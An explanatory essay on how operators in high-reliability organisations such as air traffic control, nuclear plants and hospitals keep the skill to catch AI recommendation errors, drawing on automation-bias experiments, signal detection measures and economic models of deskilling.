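# How human operators in high-reliability organisations keep the skill to check AI

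## High-reliability organisations and what it takes to check an AI

A high-reliability organisation runs hazardous, complex operations with very few serious accidents. Nuclear plants and air traffic control centres are the standard examples, and airlines and many hospitals try to work the same way. In all of them, software based on artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to recommend actions, such as rerouting a flight, consulting a procedure or considering a diagnosis. The operator is the person who acts on or approves these recommendations in live work, such as a pilot, controller, reactor operator or doctor. Organisations rely on operators to catch the AI's mistakes, which takes skill, and people mostly keep a skill by using it. If the AI makes the routine judgements, operators may lose the practice through which they learned to judge.

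### The Berkeley studies and their critic

The idea of high reliability grew out of an argument about accidents. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after operators misread a small local fault and it grew into a crisis. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory on the case in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that systems are prone to disaster when they combine two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. The second is tight coupling, which means that one failure leads to the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that people cannot step in. In his view, good management cannot rule out a catastrophe in a system with both properties, which is why he called such accidents normal.

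Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, asked instead why some organisations that ran systems of this kind hardly ever failed. They studied air traffic control, US Navy aircraft carriers and both the power grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. The carriers surprised them most. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes ships whose crews turned over almost completely every forty months and whose manuals covered only a fraction of the job. Continual training made up for this. All but the most junior people aboard were teaching and learning at once, and the ship seemed to the researchers like "one gigantic school". When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during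 a demanding exercise, at visibly higher risk. The researchers also warned that stable, routine work without much challenge threatens reliability because it lets people relax their vigilance. An AI that handles the ordinary cases could well make work more like this.

In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld drew five principles from the case studies. The carrier article, published twelve years earlier, contains an example of each.

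- Preoccupation with failure: people treat small errors and near misses as warnings. The Navy's written flight procedures amount to a collection of past mistakes, with rules that block actions known to end badly.
- Reluctance to simplify: people keep more than one reading of a situation alive. Young officers rotate in and question the standard procedures, old chief petty officers defend them, and the quarrel exposes every detail to fresh scrutiny.
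- Sensitivity to operations: someone always knows the present state of the system. During landings as many as a dozen people may follow the settings of the arresting gear, the machinery that stops an aircraft on deck, and they react at once to anything out of the ordinary.
- Commitment to resilience: people prepare to recover from surprises. Most carrier officers know several jobs besides their own and could take them over in an emergency.
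- Deference to expertise: authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. The lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, and nobody penalises him for being wrong.

The last of these habits can disappear quickly. Aboard the US submarine Greeneville, the sonar operator and the flight control technician did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their job descriptions required them to. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2003) described a culture that fell from high to low reliability within hours.

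The Berkeley work could not show that the practices caused the safety, because the researchers picked organisations with good records and had not yet compared them with others. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the field, adds that they studied subunits, such as flight operations, which need not resemble the rest of a ship. Even the most striking figure is incomplete. By April 1987 aircraft had made 250,000 arrested landings on the carrier Enterprise, which required about a million settings of the arresting gear, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. But crews did not document the wrong settings they caught and corrected, so we know how rarely an error got through, but not how many errors the checkers faced or what share they found.

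Perrow's followers also reply that safeguards are parts of the system too, and that every added part can interact with the others in unforeseen ways. The carriers suggest that an added check is worth having when it is separate from what it checks. Separate teams in separate compartments set each of the four arresting engines by hand, so a mistake shared by all four could come only from the tower, where other cross-checks were in place. An operator who sees the situation only through the AI's own display lacks this separation, so if the AI misreads the weather, the operator will too.

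Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, applied the theory to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He argued that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organisation, because a dependable program is not enough if the organisation around it cannot handle its errors. For example, police staff with time to examine every face-recognition match might use the technology reliably, but an officer whose body camera flags a face during an armed confrontation could not. Dietterich concluded that organisations should not deploy AI at all in situations like the officer's. He also proposed that the AI should monitor the human team for complacency and overconfidence, and be able to halt operations. His argument as a whole is from analogy, without a test behind it. The proposed monitor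 might catch a tired team, but it cannot replace the team's check on the AI, because it relies on the AI being right.

### Where AI recommendations enter the work

On 21 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced an air traffic management system called SMART in the airspace around Washington, D.C., and on 10 November it announced that the system would be extended to all 22 of the country's en route control centres. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict congestion. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and forward scheduling proposals to a national command centre in Virginia. The proposals then go to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Both Ryan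 and the FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, state that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

So several people stand between the software and the aircraft, but it is harder to tell whether they could spot a bad proposal. The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights between September and 10 November, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These figures measure efficiency, and they would look the same whether managers had weighed each proposal or approved it without checking. The controllers' union told Daleo that it had no part in the system's design, testing or implementation (Daleo, 2026, *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*). On 24 November, 24 House Democrats asked the agency for proof that it had validated the system, and for its plans to keep traffic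 moving if the software fails (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*).

Airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, already use technology from the same supplier, Air Space Intelligence. A manager at Alaska Airlines told OPB that it took a while to convince its dispatchers that the tool was only a "decision-making aid" (*The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, 2026).

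In nuclear power the advice is less direct. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) describes a generative AI tool that Diablo Canyon, one of the Berkeley group's own sites, installed to help workers search technical documents. Its maker, Atomic Canyon, launched an assistant for the wider US fleet in August 2026, which industry bodies helped to develop, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that by October nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations and most had accepted. Although none of this means that an AI runs a reactor, a search tool influences which pages a worker reads, and a worker who does not know that a relevant procedure exists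 is unlikely to notice that it is missing from the results.

These tools require different work from people than an autopilot or an alarm does. An autopilot carries out a task itself, such as holding an altitude, while the pilot watches the result. An alarm signals that a measurement has crossed a limit and leaves the person to work out the cause and the response. These tools recommend a response. Bloomberg Law's *FAA Taps Air Space Intelligence for AI Traffic Control Tool* (2026) described one of the supplier's tools for the FAA as identifying congestion or possible conflicts and also providing solutions. The operator then has to judge a solution to a problem that he or she may never have worked through, and judging it well can take nearly as much knowledge as finding it.

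### How a human check fails

Suppose a planning tool recommends sending twelve more flights through a sector of airspace that will soon be too busy for them, and the operator approves. The approval has at least three possible explanations.

An operator who has watched a screen for hours with little to do may not have noticed that a storm has closed the neighbouring sector. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person monitoring a system loses track of its state and then takes over slowly or badly. Better information helps, such as a clearer display or a proper briefing, and so does taking an active part in the work before the moment of decision.

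Alternatively, the operator may have known about the storm and been able to do the sum, but approved the AI's answer because the tool is nearly always right. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to miss problems it does not flag. A better display would do little for this operator, who already had the facts. The remedy has to change how the operator reaches a judgement, for example by having operators write down their own answer before they see the AI's.

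Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had, through lack of use. Here the operator was alert, suspicious of the tool and aware of the storm, but after years of accepting the tool's estimates could no longer work out how many aircraft the sector can hold. Asking for an independent answer first would only produce a poor independent answer. This operator needs practice without the tool, and the organisation needs to test unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the AI switched off or withheld. Licensing rules for pilots and reactor operators already require practice and testing of this general kind. (A recruit who has only ever worked with the AI may fail in the same way without having lost anything, and needs the original training.)

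In each of these cases the operator approves the same recommendation, so an incident log can't show which failure occurred, but a simulator could. A trainer would brief the operator fully on the situation and repeat the case. If the error persists, the trainer would repeat it with the AI's advice hidden, and if it still persists, the skill is probably missing. The failures also make one another worse. People who doubt their own judgement have more reason to defer to the tool, and people who always defer get less practice. This is close to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation in 1983.

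### Hits, misses and false alarms

Counting accidents is not enough to judge how well an operator checks an AI. In the example below, an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A hit is a wrong recommendation that the operator rejects, and a miss is a wrong one that the operator approves. A false alarm is a right recommendation that the operator rejects. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by 20, and the false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by 980. The table gives invented results for five operators.

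| Operator | Hits (of 20) | Misses | False alarms (of 980) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 980 |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 0 | 980 | 20 |
| Skilled | 15 | 5 | 49 | 946 |
| Equally skilled, more suspicious | 18 | 2 | 147 | 851 |
| Out of practice | 8 | 12 | 49 | 939 |

Approving everything leaves the organisation where it would be with no checker. Rejecting everything stops all 20 errors but also discards 980 pieces of good advice, which leaves the organisation where it would be with no AI. Both are useless as checks because the decision does not depend on the recommendation. The hit rate therefore equals the false-alarm rate. Both are 0% if the operator approves everything, 100% if the operator rejects everything, and about 50% if the operator tosses a coin. A check is informative only if the operator rejects wrong advice more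 often than right advice.

The last column shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure. The operator who approves everything makes 98% of decisions correctly, a higher share than the skilled operator. The out-of-practice operator lets through 12 errors and the skilled one lets through 5, but their totals differ by only seven decisions in a thousand. With a good AI, errors are rare, so even a serious loss of skill barely changes overall accuracy.

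Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology these terms come from, separates skill from caution. Its usual measure of skill is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The skilled operator, with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, has a d′ of about 2.3. The more suspicious operator, with rates of 90% and 15%, has about the same d′, with three more hits and 98 more false alarms. The operator who is out of practice has a d′ of about 1.4. Telling that person to be more sceptical would raise both rates without changing d′, so a warning about automation bias cannot repair deskilling.

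Some writers use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that were wrong. Dietterich gives a rate of 91.3% in this sense for police face recognition in South Wales, where 15 deployments produced 2,451 false alarms and caught 234 wanted people. By that measure, the skilled operator's rate was 77%, because 49 of the 64 rejections were wrong, although it was only 5% in the sense used here. A manager who sees three in four objections turn out to be wrong may well press the operator to object less.

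In live work nobody has the table, because nobody knows in advance which 20 recommendations are wrong. An organisation can name a checker, collect the approvals and have no accidents for years without learning its verification capacity, which is the ability of its people to detect a specified kind of error without the automated tool that usually finds it. *Organizing for Reliability* retells an old army story about an inspecting officer who asked the purpose of one step in a gun drill. No one knew until a veteran of the First World War explained that the man was holding the horses. The book suggests that high-reliability organisations may also keep steps that have outlived their purpose. Human approval could become one of them, so any organisation that relies on it should be asked for evidence that the person named as the check can still perform it.

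## Why a better AI can leave weaker human checkers

A better AI can make operators more likely to lose their skills. It leaves them fewer routine cases to learn on, and because it handles those cases well, the organisation has less reason to pay for other practice. Psychologists have described this problem since the early 1980s. In recent economic models, skill can decline even when an organisation foresees the decline and bears the full cost of its mistakes.

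### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about continuous-process industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator with the rest, which was mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Taking over is the hardest part of the job because something has usually gone wrong already, so the process needs unusual actions. The operator then needs to be more skilled than average, despite having had less practice.

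Her example of a manual skill was moving a plant's output to a new level. An experienced operator does this smoothly in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. An operator who has spent a long time only monitoring the plant may have become a novice again, and will find it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy control.

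Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching without practical exercises does little good. The people who monitored automated plants in Bainbridge's day had once run them by hand. She reported a concern that the plants were "riding on" these operators' skills, and that later generations would not have them. An organisation could therefore see its veterans catch an AI's errors for ten years and wrongly conclude that the arrangement was stable.

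She also saw a difficulty in asking people to check a computer that the organisation had installed because it made better decisions than they did. They cannot follow its calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear what they should judge by. Computers that only give advice have the same problem, because an operator who follows advice gets no practice in working out an answer. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

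Bainbridge based her argument on a handful of studies of control tasks and did not try to calculate how much training would be enough. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They add that people who use such agents from the start may never acquire the skills needed to step in.

### What extra skill is worth beside a good checker

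Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, quantify the problem by modelling an organisation in which people and an automated checker look for the same kind of error. Their example is a software service whose staff review changes with an automated analysis tool. In air traffic management, the checker might be a program that screens proposed reroutes for any that would overload a sector. Sometimes the checker becomes unavailable, or too unreliable to use because the work has changed so much, and people have to find the errors themselves.

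The model measures their ability to do so with d′, which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), as in the previous section. When two sources of evidence are independent, their contributions add up in the square of d′. (For the same reason, averaging four independent measurements halves the error instead of quartering it.) This gives

d′² = baseline evidence + human capability + the checker's contribution.

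Baseline evidence is what people could notice without training in this task. Human capability is what training and practice add to that baseline, and a checker who fails contributes nothing.

In the middle case of three, baseline evidence is 0.25 and human capability is 2.46, so without the checker d′² is 2.71 and d′ is about 1.645. Gan and Gan fix the false-alarm rate at 5%, for which z is −1.645. Adding this to d′ gives a z(hit rate) of zero, so people working alone detect 50.0% of the errors. The working checker adds 6.25 to d′², which brings it to 8.96 and d′ to 2.993. z(hit rate) is then 1.348, and people and checker together detect 91.1% of the errors.

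Extra evidence adds less and less as detection approaches 100%. Suppose training raises people's capability from 0.48 to 2.46. According to the formula, while the checker works, this raises detection from 53% to 72% beside a weak checker, which contributes 2.25, but only from 99.3% to 99.6% beside a strong one, which contributes 16. If the checker fails, the same training raises detection by more than 28 percentage points in both cases.

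Gan and Gan then simulated three organisations that differ only in their checkers. Each organisation loses 15% of its human capability per period and can replace it through practice or training. Practice means doing some routine work by hand, which is slower than automation, while training costs money. The checker is down for a fifth of the time on average, and the organisation pays for all the harm from missed errors. Each organisation chooses the amounts of practice and training that minimise the expected total of these costs. The table shows the results after a long spell without a failure. All the figures are simulated, using parameters that the modellers chose for illustration.

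| Checker | Checker's contribution to d′² | Routine work kept for practice | Human capability | Detection, checker working | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the simulation, replacing the weak checker with the strong one raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% on ordinary days but lowers it from 75.0% to 21.5% on the day the checker fails. That is not far above the 12.6% that people with no training for the task would catch. Nobody in the simulation was careless or passed the damage on to someone else. Practice disappeared first because the first units of training cost less, and a little training remained even with the strong checker.

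Over a long run of working and failed periods, the organisation with the strong checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the weak checker, 8.8% against 15.0%. During failures alone it misses more, 41.3% against 23.0%. The overall averages depend on the assumption that errors are no more common when the checker is down. In practice, one event can both make the checker fail and make errors more common. For example, a software change can disable the checker and introduce faults, or a freak storm can take traffic outside the patterns a planning tool can handle.

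Recovery in the simulation is probably too easy. Retraining starts at once and takes effect in the next period, which is why the gap between the strong and the weak checker shrinks to about six points after ten periods. This is possible only because everyone knows that the checker has failed. If a checker keeps approving recommendations but misses errors, nobody starts retraining, and people may take the lack of objections as reassurance.

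The results also worsen when other people, such as passengers or patients, bear part of the harm. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps a human capability of 0.57, compared with 2.46 if it bears all of it. When the checker first fails, the organisation detects 23% of errors rather than 50%. Liability could correct that shortfall, but it would not change the results in the table, which already assume that each organisation bears all the harm.

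### Reserves and detection floors

Organisations could wait to retrain staff until the checker has a long failure, and cost-minimising organisations in Gan and Gan's model do something like this. The paper compares two checkers that an uptime figure would not distinguish. Each is down 20% of the time, but one fails at random and the other in long stretches. With random failures, a first unit of human capability is worth the same whether or not the checker is working today. With long failures, it is worth more than twice as much once a failure has begun, so the organisation has reason to wait and invest then.

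Errors that arrive before new training takes effect will get through unless the organisation already holds enough skill to catch them. Suppose people need a capability of 1 to meet some target, they lose 10% of their capability each period, and training that begins when the checker fails takes four periods to help. If they start at 1, their capability is 0.90 at the second decision, 0.81 at the third and 0.729 at the fourth. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, they must start with the required capability divided by q^(L−1), where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training takes effect.

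The required reserve grows quickly with the loss rate and the length of the wait. At the simulation's 15% loss rate, the same wait requires a reserve of 1.63, and at a 10% loss rate, a wait of eight periods requires 2.09. The organisation can hold a smaller reserve if current trainees will qualify in time, or if working by hand during the failure maintains people's skill. It also needs no cover for periods after the checker returns.

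The target could be a detection floor, a minimum share of specified errors that people must be able to catch while the automated check is unavailable. An organisation that minimises its expected cost gives little weight to a rare failure, because it multiplies the damage by the chance that the failure occurs. With a floor, people must be able to catch the required share however unlikely the failure is. A floor therefore suits organisations with very few serious accidents, because they have little experience from which to estimate how often their checks will fail or for how long.

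In the simulation, a floor of 50% adds no cost with the weak or the middle checker, because those organisations would meet it anyway. With the strong checker, it raises the cost per period by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 in the model's units. That is still a third less than the 1.203 with the middle checker, so a floor keeps most of the savings from the better checker. For an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm, the same floor would raise costs with any of the three checkers, and by more as the checker improves, so such an organisation is unlikely to adopt a floor without outside pressure.

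People can also make up for lost skill by objecting more readily. If the organisation with the strong checker lets its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% during a failure, detection at the start rises from 21.5% to 50.6% without any training. With the middle checker, it rises from 50.0% to 78.9%. Keeping detection at 90% or above would require a human capability of 8.31 at the 5% false-alarm rate and 4.26 at the 20% rate. However, at the higher rate people would hold back 150 more of every 1,000 good recommendations. In a planning office that may only cause delays, but an emergency department that holds back correct treatment may harm patients.

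### Why rarer failures call for more practice

The three simulated checkers detect different amounts but fail equally often. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) treats the frequency of failure separately. In its model, a firm decides what share of the work to route through a person, called engagement (h), and leaves the rest to the AI alone. The person learns from engaged work when the AI fails and they have to cope without it, and loses skill when the AI does the job.

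Let π be the probability that the AI fails, φ the rate at which people learn from failures, and γ the rate at which skill erodes when the AI works without them. Learning is then proportional to φπh and erosion to γ(1 − h). (The full expressions also contain the gap between the person's skill and the AI's, and the probability that the AI works, but these appear on both sides and cancel.) Skill stays level when the two are equal, which gives a minimum engagement share of

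h = γ/(φπ + γ).

As π falls, h rises. Singh and colleagues call this the automation paradox, and Bauer (2026) calls it the reliability paradox in *The Institutional Window*. A more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from, but their skill still erodes whenever the AI works without them, so they must take part in a larger share of the work to maintain the same level of skill.

Bauer also worked out what happens if people learn something from checking correct output. The table shows the results of both versions of the formula for invented values, with γ at 0.1 and φ at 0.5.

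| AI fails in | Share needed if only failures teach | If a correct output teaches a tenth as much as a failure | If it teaches half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of cases | 50% | 42% | 25% |
| 10% | 67% | 51% | 27% |
| 5% | 80% | 58% | 28% |
| 1% | 95% | 65% | 28% |

If people learn only from the AI's failures, cutting its failure rate from 20% to 1% nearly doubles the required share. A required share of 95% leaves little point in having the AI. Using rough values for several professions, Bauer arrives at 75% for software development and 92% for radiology, where he assumes the AI fails in only 10% of cases. He chose these parameters for illustration and did not estimate them. The radiology figure falls to 67% if people learn half as much from a correct output as from a failure.

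Bauer points out that the paradox holds unless a correct output teaches as much as a failure. The share does still rise in the last column of the table, but by only three percentage points, which an organisation could ignore. How much the paradox matters in practice therefore depends on how much people learn from agreeing with an AI that is right, and nobody has measured that for operators. Bauer believes they learn almost nothing, because inexperienced readers of mammograms judge much worse when the AI's suggestion is wrong. But that shows how a suggestion sways people in the moment, not what they learn over a year of checking.

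Some experiments suggest that people can learn a good deal from correct output. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that practising cover letters with an AI tool could improve people's later writing, although lay forecasters expected it to hold them back. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes students who learned more in the same time with AI and still did better on unaided tests a week later. It also reports earlier evidence that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones, which would fit Bainbridge's worry about the generation after the veterans.

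These people were mostly learning a skill and had reason to study the AI's work. An operator approving the 200th correct reroute of the week may not study it at all. Bainbridge wrote that people told to log instrument readings can write down the numbers without noticing what they are.

The formula has two other weak points. It covers only people who are less skilled than the AI, and Singh and colleagues assume that anyone at or above the AI's level keeps their skill without practice. Those people may be the experts an organisation relies on to catch the AI's mistakes. The formula also leaves out anything people learn outside live work. A simulator can present failures far more often than the AI produces them, so an organisation can maintain skill without returning people to 95% of its cases. Bainbridge also recommended simulators, and thought it a mistake to make the live system fail more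 often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it.

### Why organisations may not correct the loss

As the AI becomes more reliable, people need more engagement to preserve their skill, but the firm wants to pay for less of it. In the basic version of Singh and colleagues' model, the firm keeps people involved only so that they can take over when the AI fails, so it involves them less when it expects fewer failures. Competition for staff can give firms a reason to keep their more skilled people involved, because people may prefer an employer whose jobs build skills they can take elsewhere. That pressure is probably weaker where only one employer offers the work, as in much of air traffic control.

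Checkers can put in less effort even when they have kept their skill. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that when people who review AI output earn more for a right final answer, the cost of keeping them checking grows without limit as the AI improves. Suppose a proper check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and catches 80% of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, checking raises the chance of a right answer by four percentage points, and a bonus of $25 per right answer makes the check worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the bonus has to be $1,250. So if an organisation rewards its checkers for good outcomes, the same reward will lose its effect as the AI improves.

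Individuals can also become dependent on AI by doing what works best at each moment. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who hands more tasks to the AI whenever its results beat their own, and whose own results get worse with less practice. In this model, two people who start out almost alike can end up with one skilled and working alone and the other unskilled and delegating everything. A more capable AI widens the range of starting points that lead to the second outcome, and for a while a person heading towards it performs better than they would have without AI.

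This trap disappears if the share of delegated work is fixed in advance. Skill then settles at a single level, although that level can be low. With the model's standard settings, a person who always delegates 30% of tasks ends up with 54% of full skill, and one who delegates half ends up with 33%. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for groups of people who copy one another's habits. These groups no longer get stuck at low skill if their members keep enough practice within their AI-assisted work. Both models are deliberately simple, but they give a reason to set a minimum amount of practice by rule instead of letting each operator decide how much help to take.

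### When skill and the tool support each other

The simulated drop from 75.0% to 21.5% depends on the assumption that skill and the checker are substitutes, meaning that a better checker makes extra skill less valuable while the checker is working. In Gan and Gan's formula, this is always true if the false-alarm rate is above 2.28%. Below that rate, the two can be complements, meaning that improving one makes the other more valuable.

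For example, if people may raise false alarms in only 1% of cases, increasing d′² from 0.5 to 1.5 lifts detection from 5.3% to 13.5%, and a further unit lifts it to 22.8%. The second unit adds more than the first because people who may object only when they are nearly certain can do little with weak evidence, and each addition lets them object in more cases. But returns grow like this only where people and checker together catch fewer than half of the errors, and at a 1% false-alarm rate they stop growing once detection reaches 28.5%. An organisation that catches so few errors has little checking to preserve. If the checker finds at least half of the errors with only the baseline evidence to help it, a better checker still leads the organisation to invest less in people.

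A more serious objection is that the formula adds the two contributions together, so it doesn't account for an expert who can tell when a task is beyond the tool, or who gets more out of its evidence than a beginner would. In the think-aloud study in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people with more knowledge of the field tended to produce more valid work with AI and to understand it better, but they also finished less of it. These associations were weak. If expertise does make AI more useful, a better tool could give an organisation more reason to train its people.

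Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reported signs of the opposite in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They paid online participants to judge whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. In an early round, accuracy on the hardest 280 sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3% when participants saw search results and quotations gathered by a second AI. By a later round, the participant pool had more practice, and unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The same help now made no significant difference, and a fuller display with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

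So the help was worth less to more skilled people, as expected if help and skill are substitutes. However, the researchers did not assign practice at random, and the participants were newcomers learning a short task. Professionals who are losing a skill after years of work might respond differently. Direct evidence that unaided performance falls after routine use of AI comes mainly from studies of colonoscopy, which cannot show that an organisation's choices about practice caused the fall.

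### When a second check or a pause will do

Some organisations don't need a large reserve of skill because they have another safeguard for when the checker fails, such as a second automated check. In Gan and Gan's formula, a floor of 90% at a 5% false-alarm rate requires a human capability of 8.31 if people work alone. A backup as informative as the middle checker would cut that to 2.06, but only if it makes different mistakes. Two programs that rely on the same faulty weather data, or a person and a program that consult the same outdated manual, may fail together.

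An organisation can also stop the work when the automation fails. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. A dispatcher whose planning tool fails can often hold flights on the ground until help arrives, and a hospital can postpone some procedures. But an air traffic controller cannot pause aircraft already in the air, so the organisation has to keep the skill to bring them down safely. Some failures unfold within seconds, as they can in a pressurised-water reactor, and Bainbridge thought people could not respond to these in time, however well trained. Plants where this can happen need a reliable automatic response, and she advised against building them if nobody can provide one and the possible damage is unacceptable.

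## Experiments on whether people catch wrong AI advice

Gan and Gan had to assume how well people detect errors, but experimenters can measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. Most participants in the recent experiments are doctors and nurses, partly because hospitals keep records of old cases for which the correct answer is known.

### Doctors and nurses misled by an AI

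In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

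| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Readers at all three levels of experience performed almost identically when the AI's suggestions were right, so a hospital with a good AI could hardly have told its experts from its beginners. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still misjudged over half of the images.

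The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% probably overstates the damage. All the readers had the supposed AI's suggestions throughout, so the higher figure includes any help from the correct ones, and nobody knows how the same readers would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study that makes this comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They evidently had the skill to find most of these cancers, so the drop reflects automation bias, not deskilling. The AI had left the cancers unmarked rather than marking something falsely, and the readers looked less carefully or took the missing mark to mean there was no cancer. A planning tool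 that fails to flag an overloaded sector could mislead a controller in the same way.

AI marks on healthy tissue can also mislead people, though perhaps not experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both times. Three readers in each group are too few to establish that expertise protects people, but the mammography results also suggest that it does.

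Nurses' results varied even more with the quality of the advice. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on ten past intensive-care cases. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10, with or without an AI's estimate of the risk of an emergency. Compared with working unaided, they did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading, according to the researchers' own article in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

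A fall of more than 100% is possible because the measure is how much more concern participants showed for emergencies than for other patients. A fall of 100% means they were equally concerned about both groups, and a larger fall means they were more concerned about the patients who were not in danger. The nurses adopted the algorithm's mistakes even on some cases that they found easy on their own. The researchers think this happened because the nurses could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong and because the prediction changed how they thought about the patient, rather than because the nurses were lazy.

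Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. Failure to catch wrong AI advice may therefore be partly a general weakness in how people take advice. However, an AI can spread bad advice further, because one faulty model may advise every hospital or control centre that uses it.

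### Wrong advice from language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce equally fluent arguments for right and wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and they could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

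These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the other three were unaffected, the loss on the faulty ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among physicians who read the bad advice. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results don't show whether it helped. But if an organisation relies on such a course to protect its operators, many errors will probably still get through.

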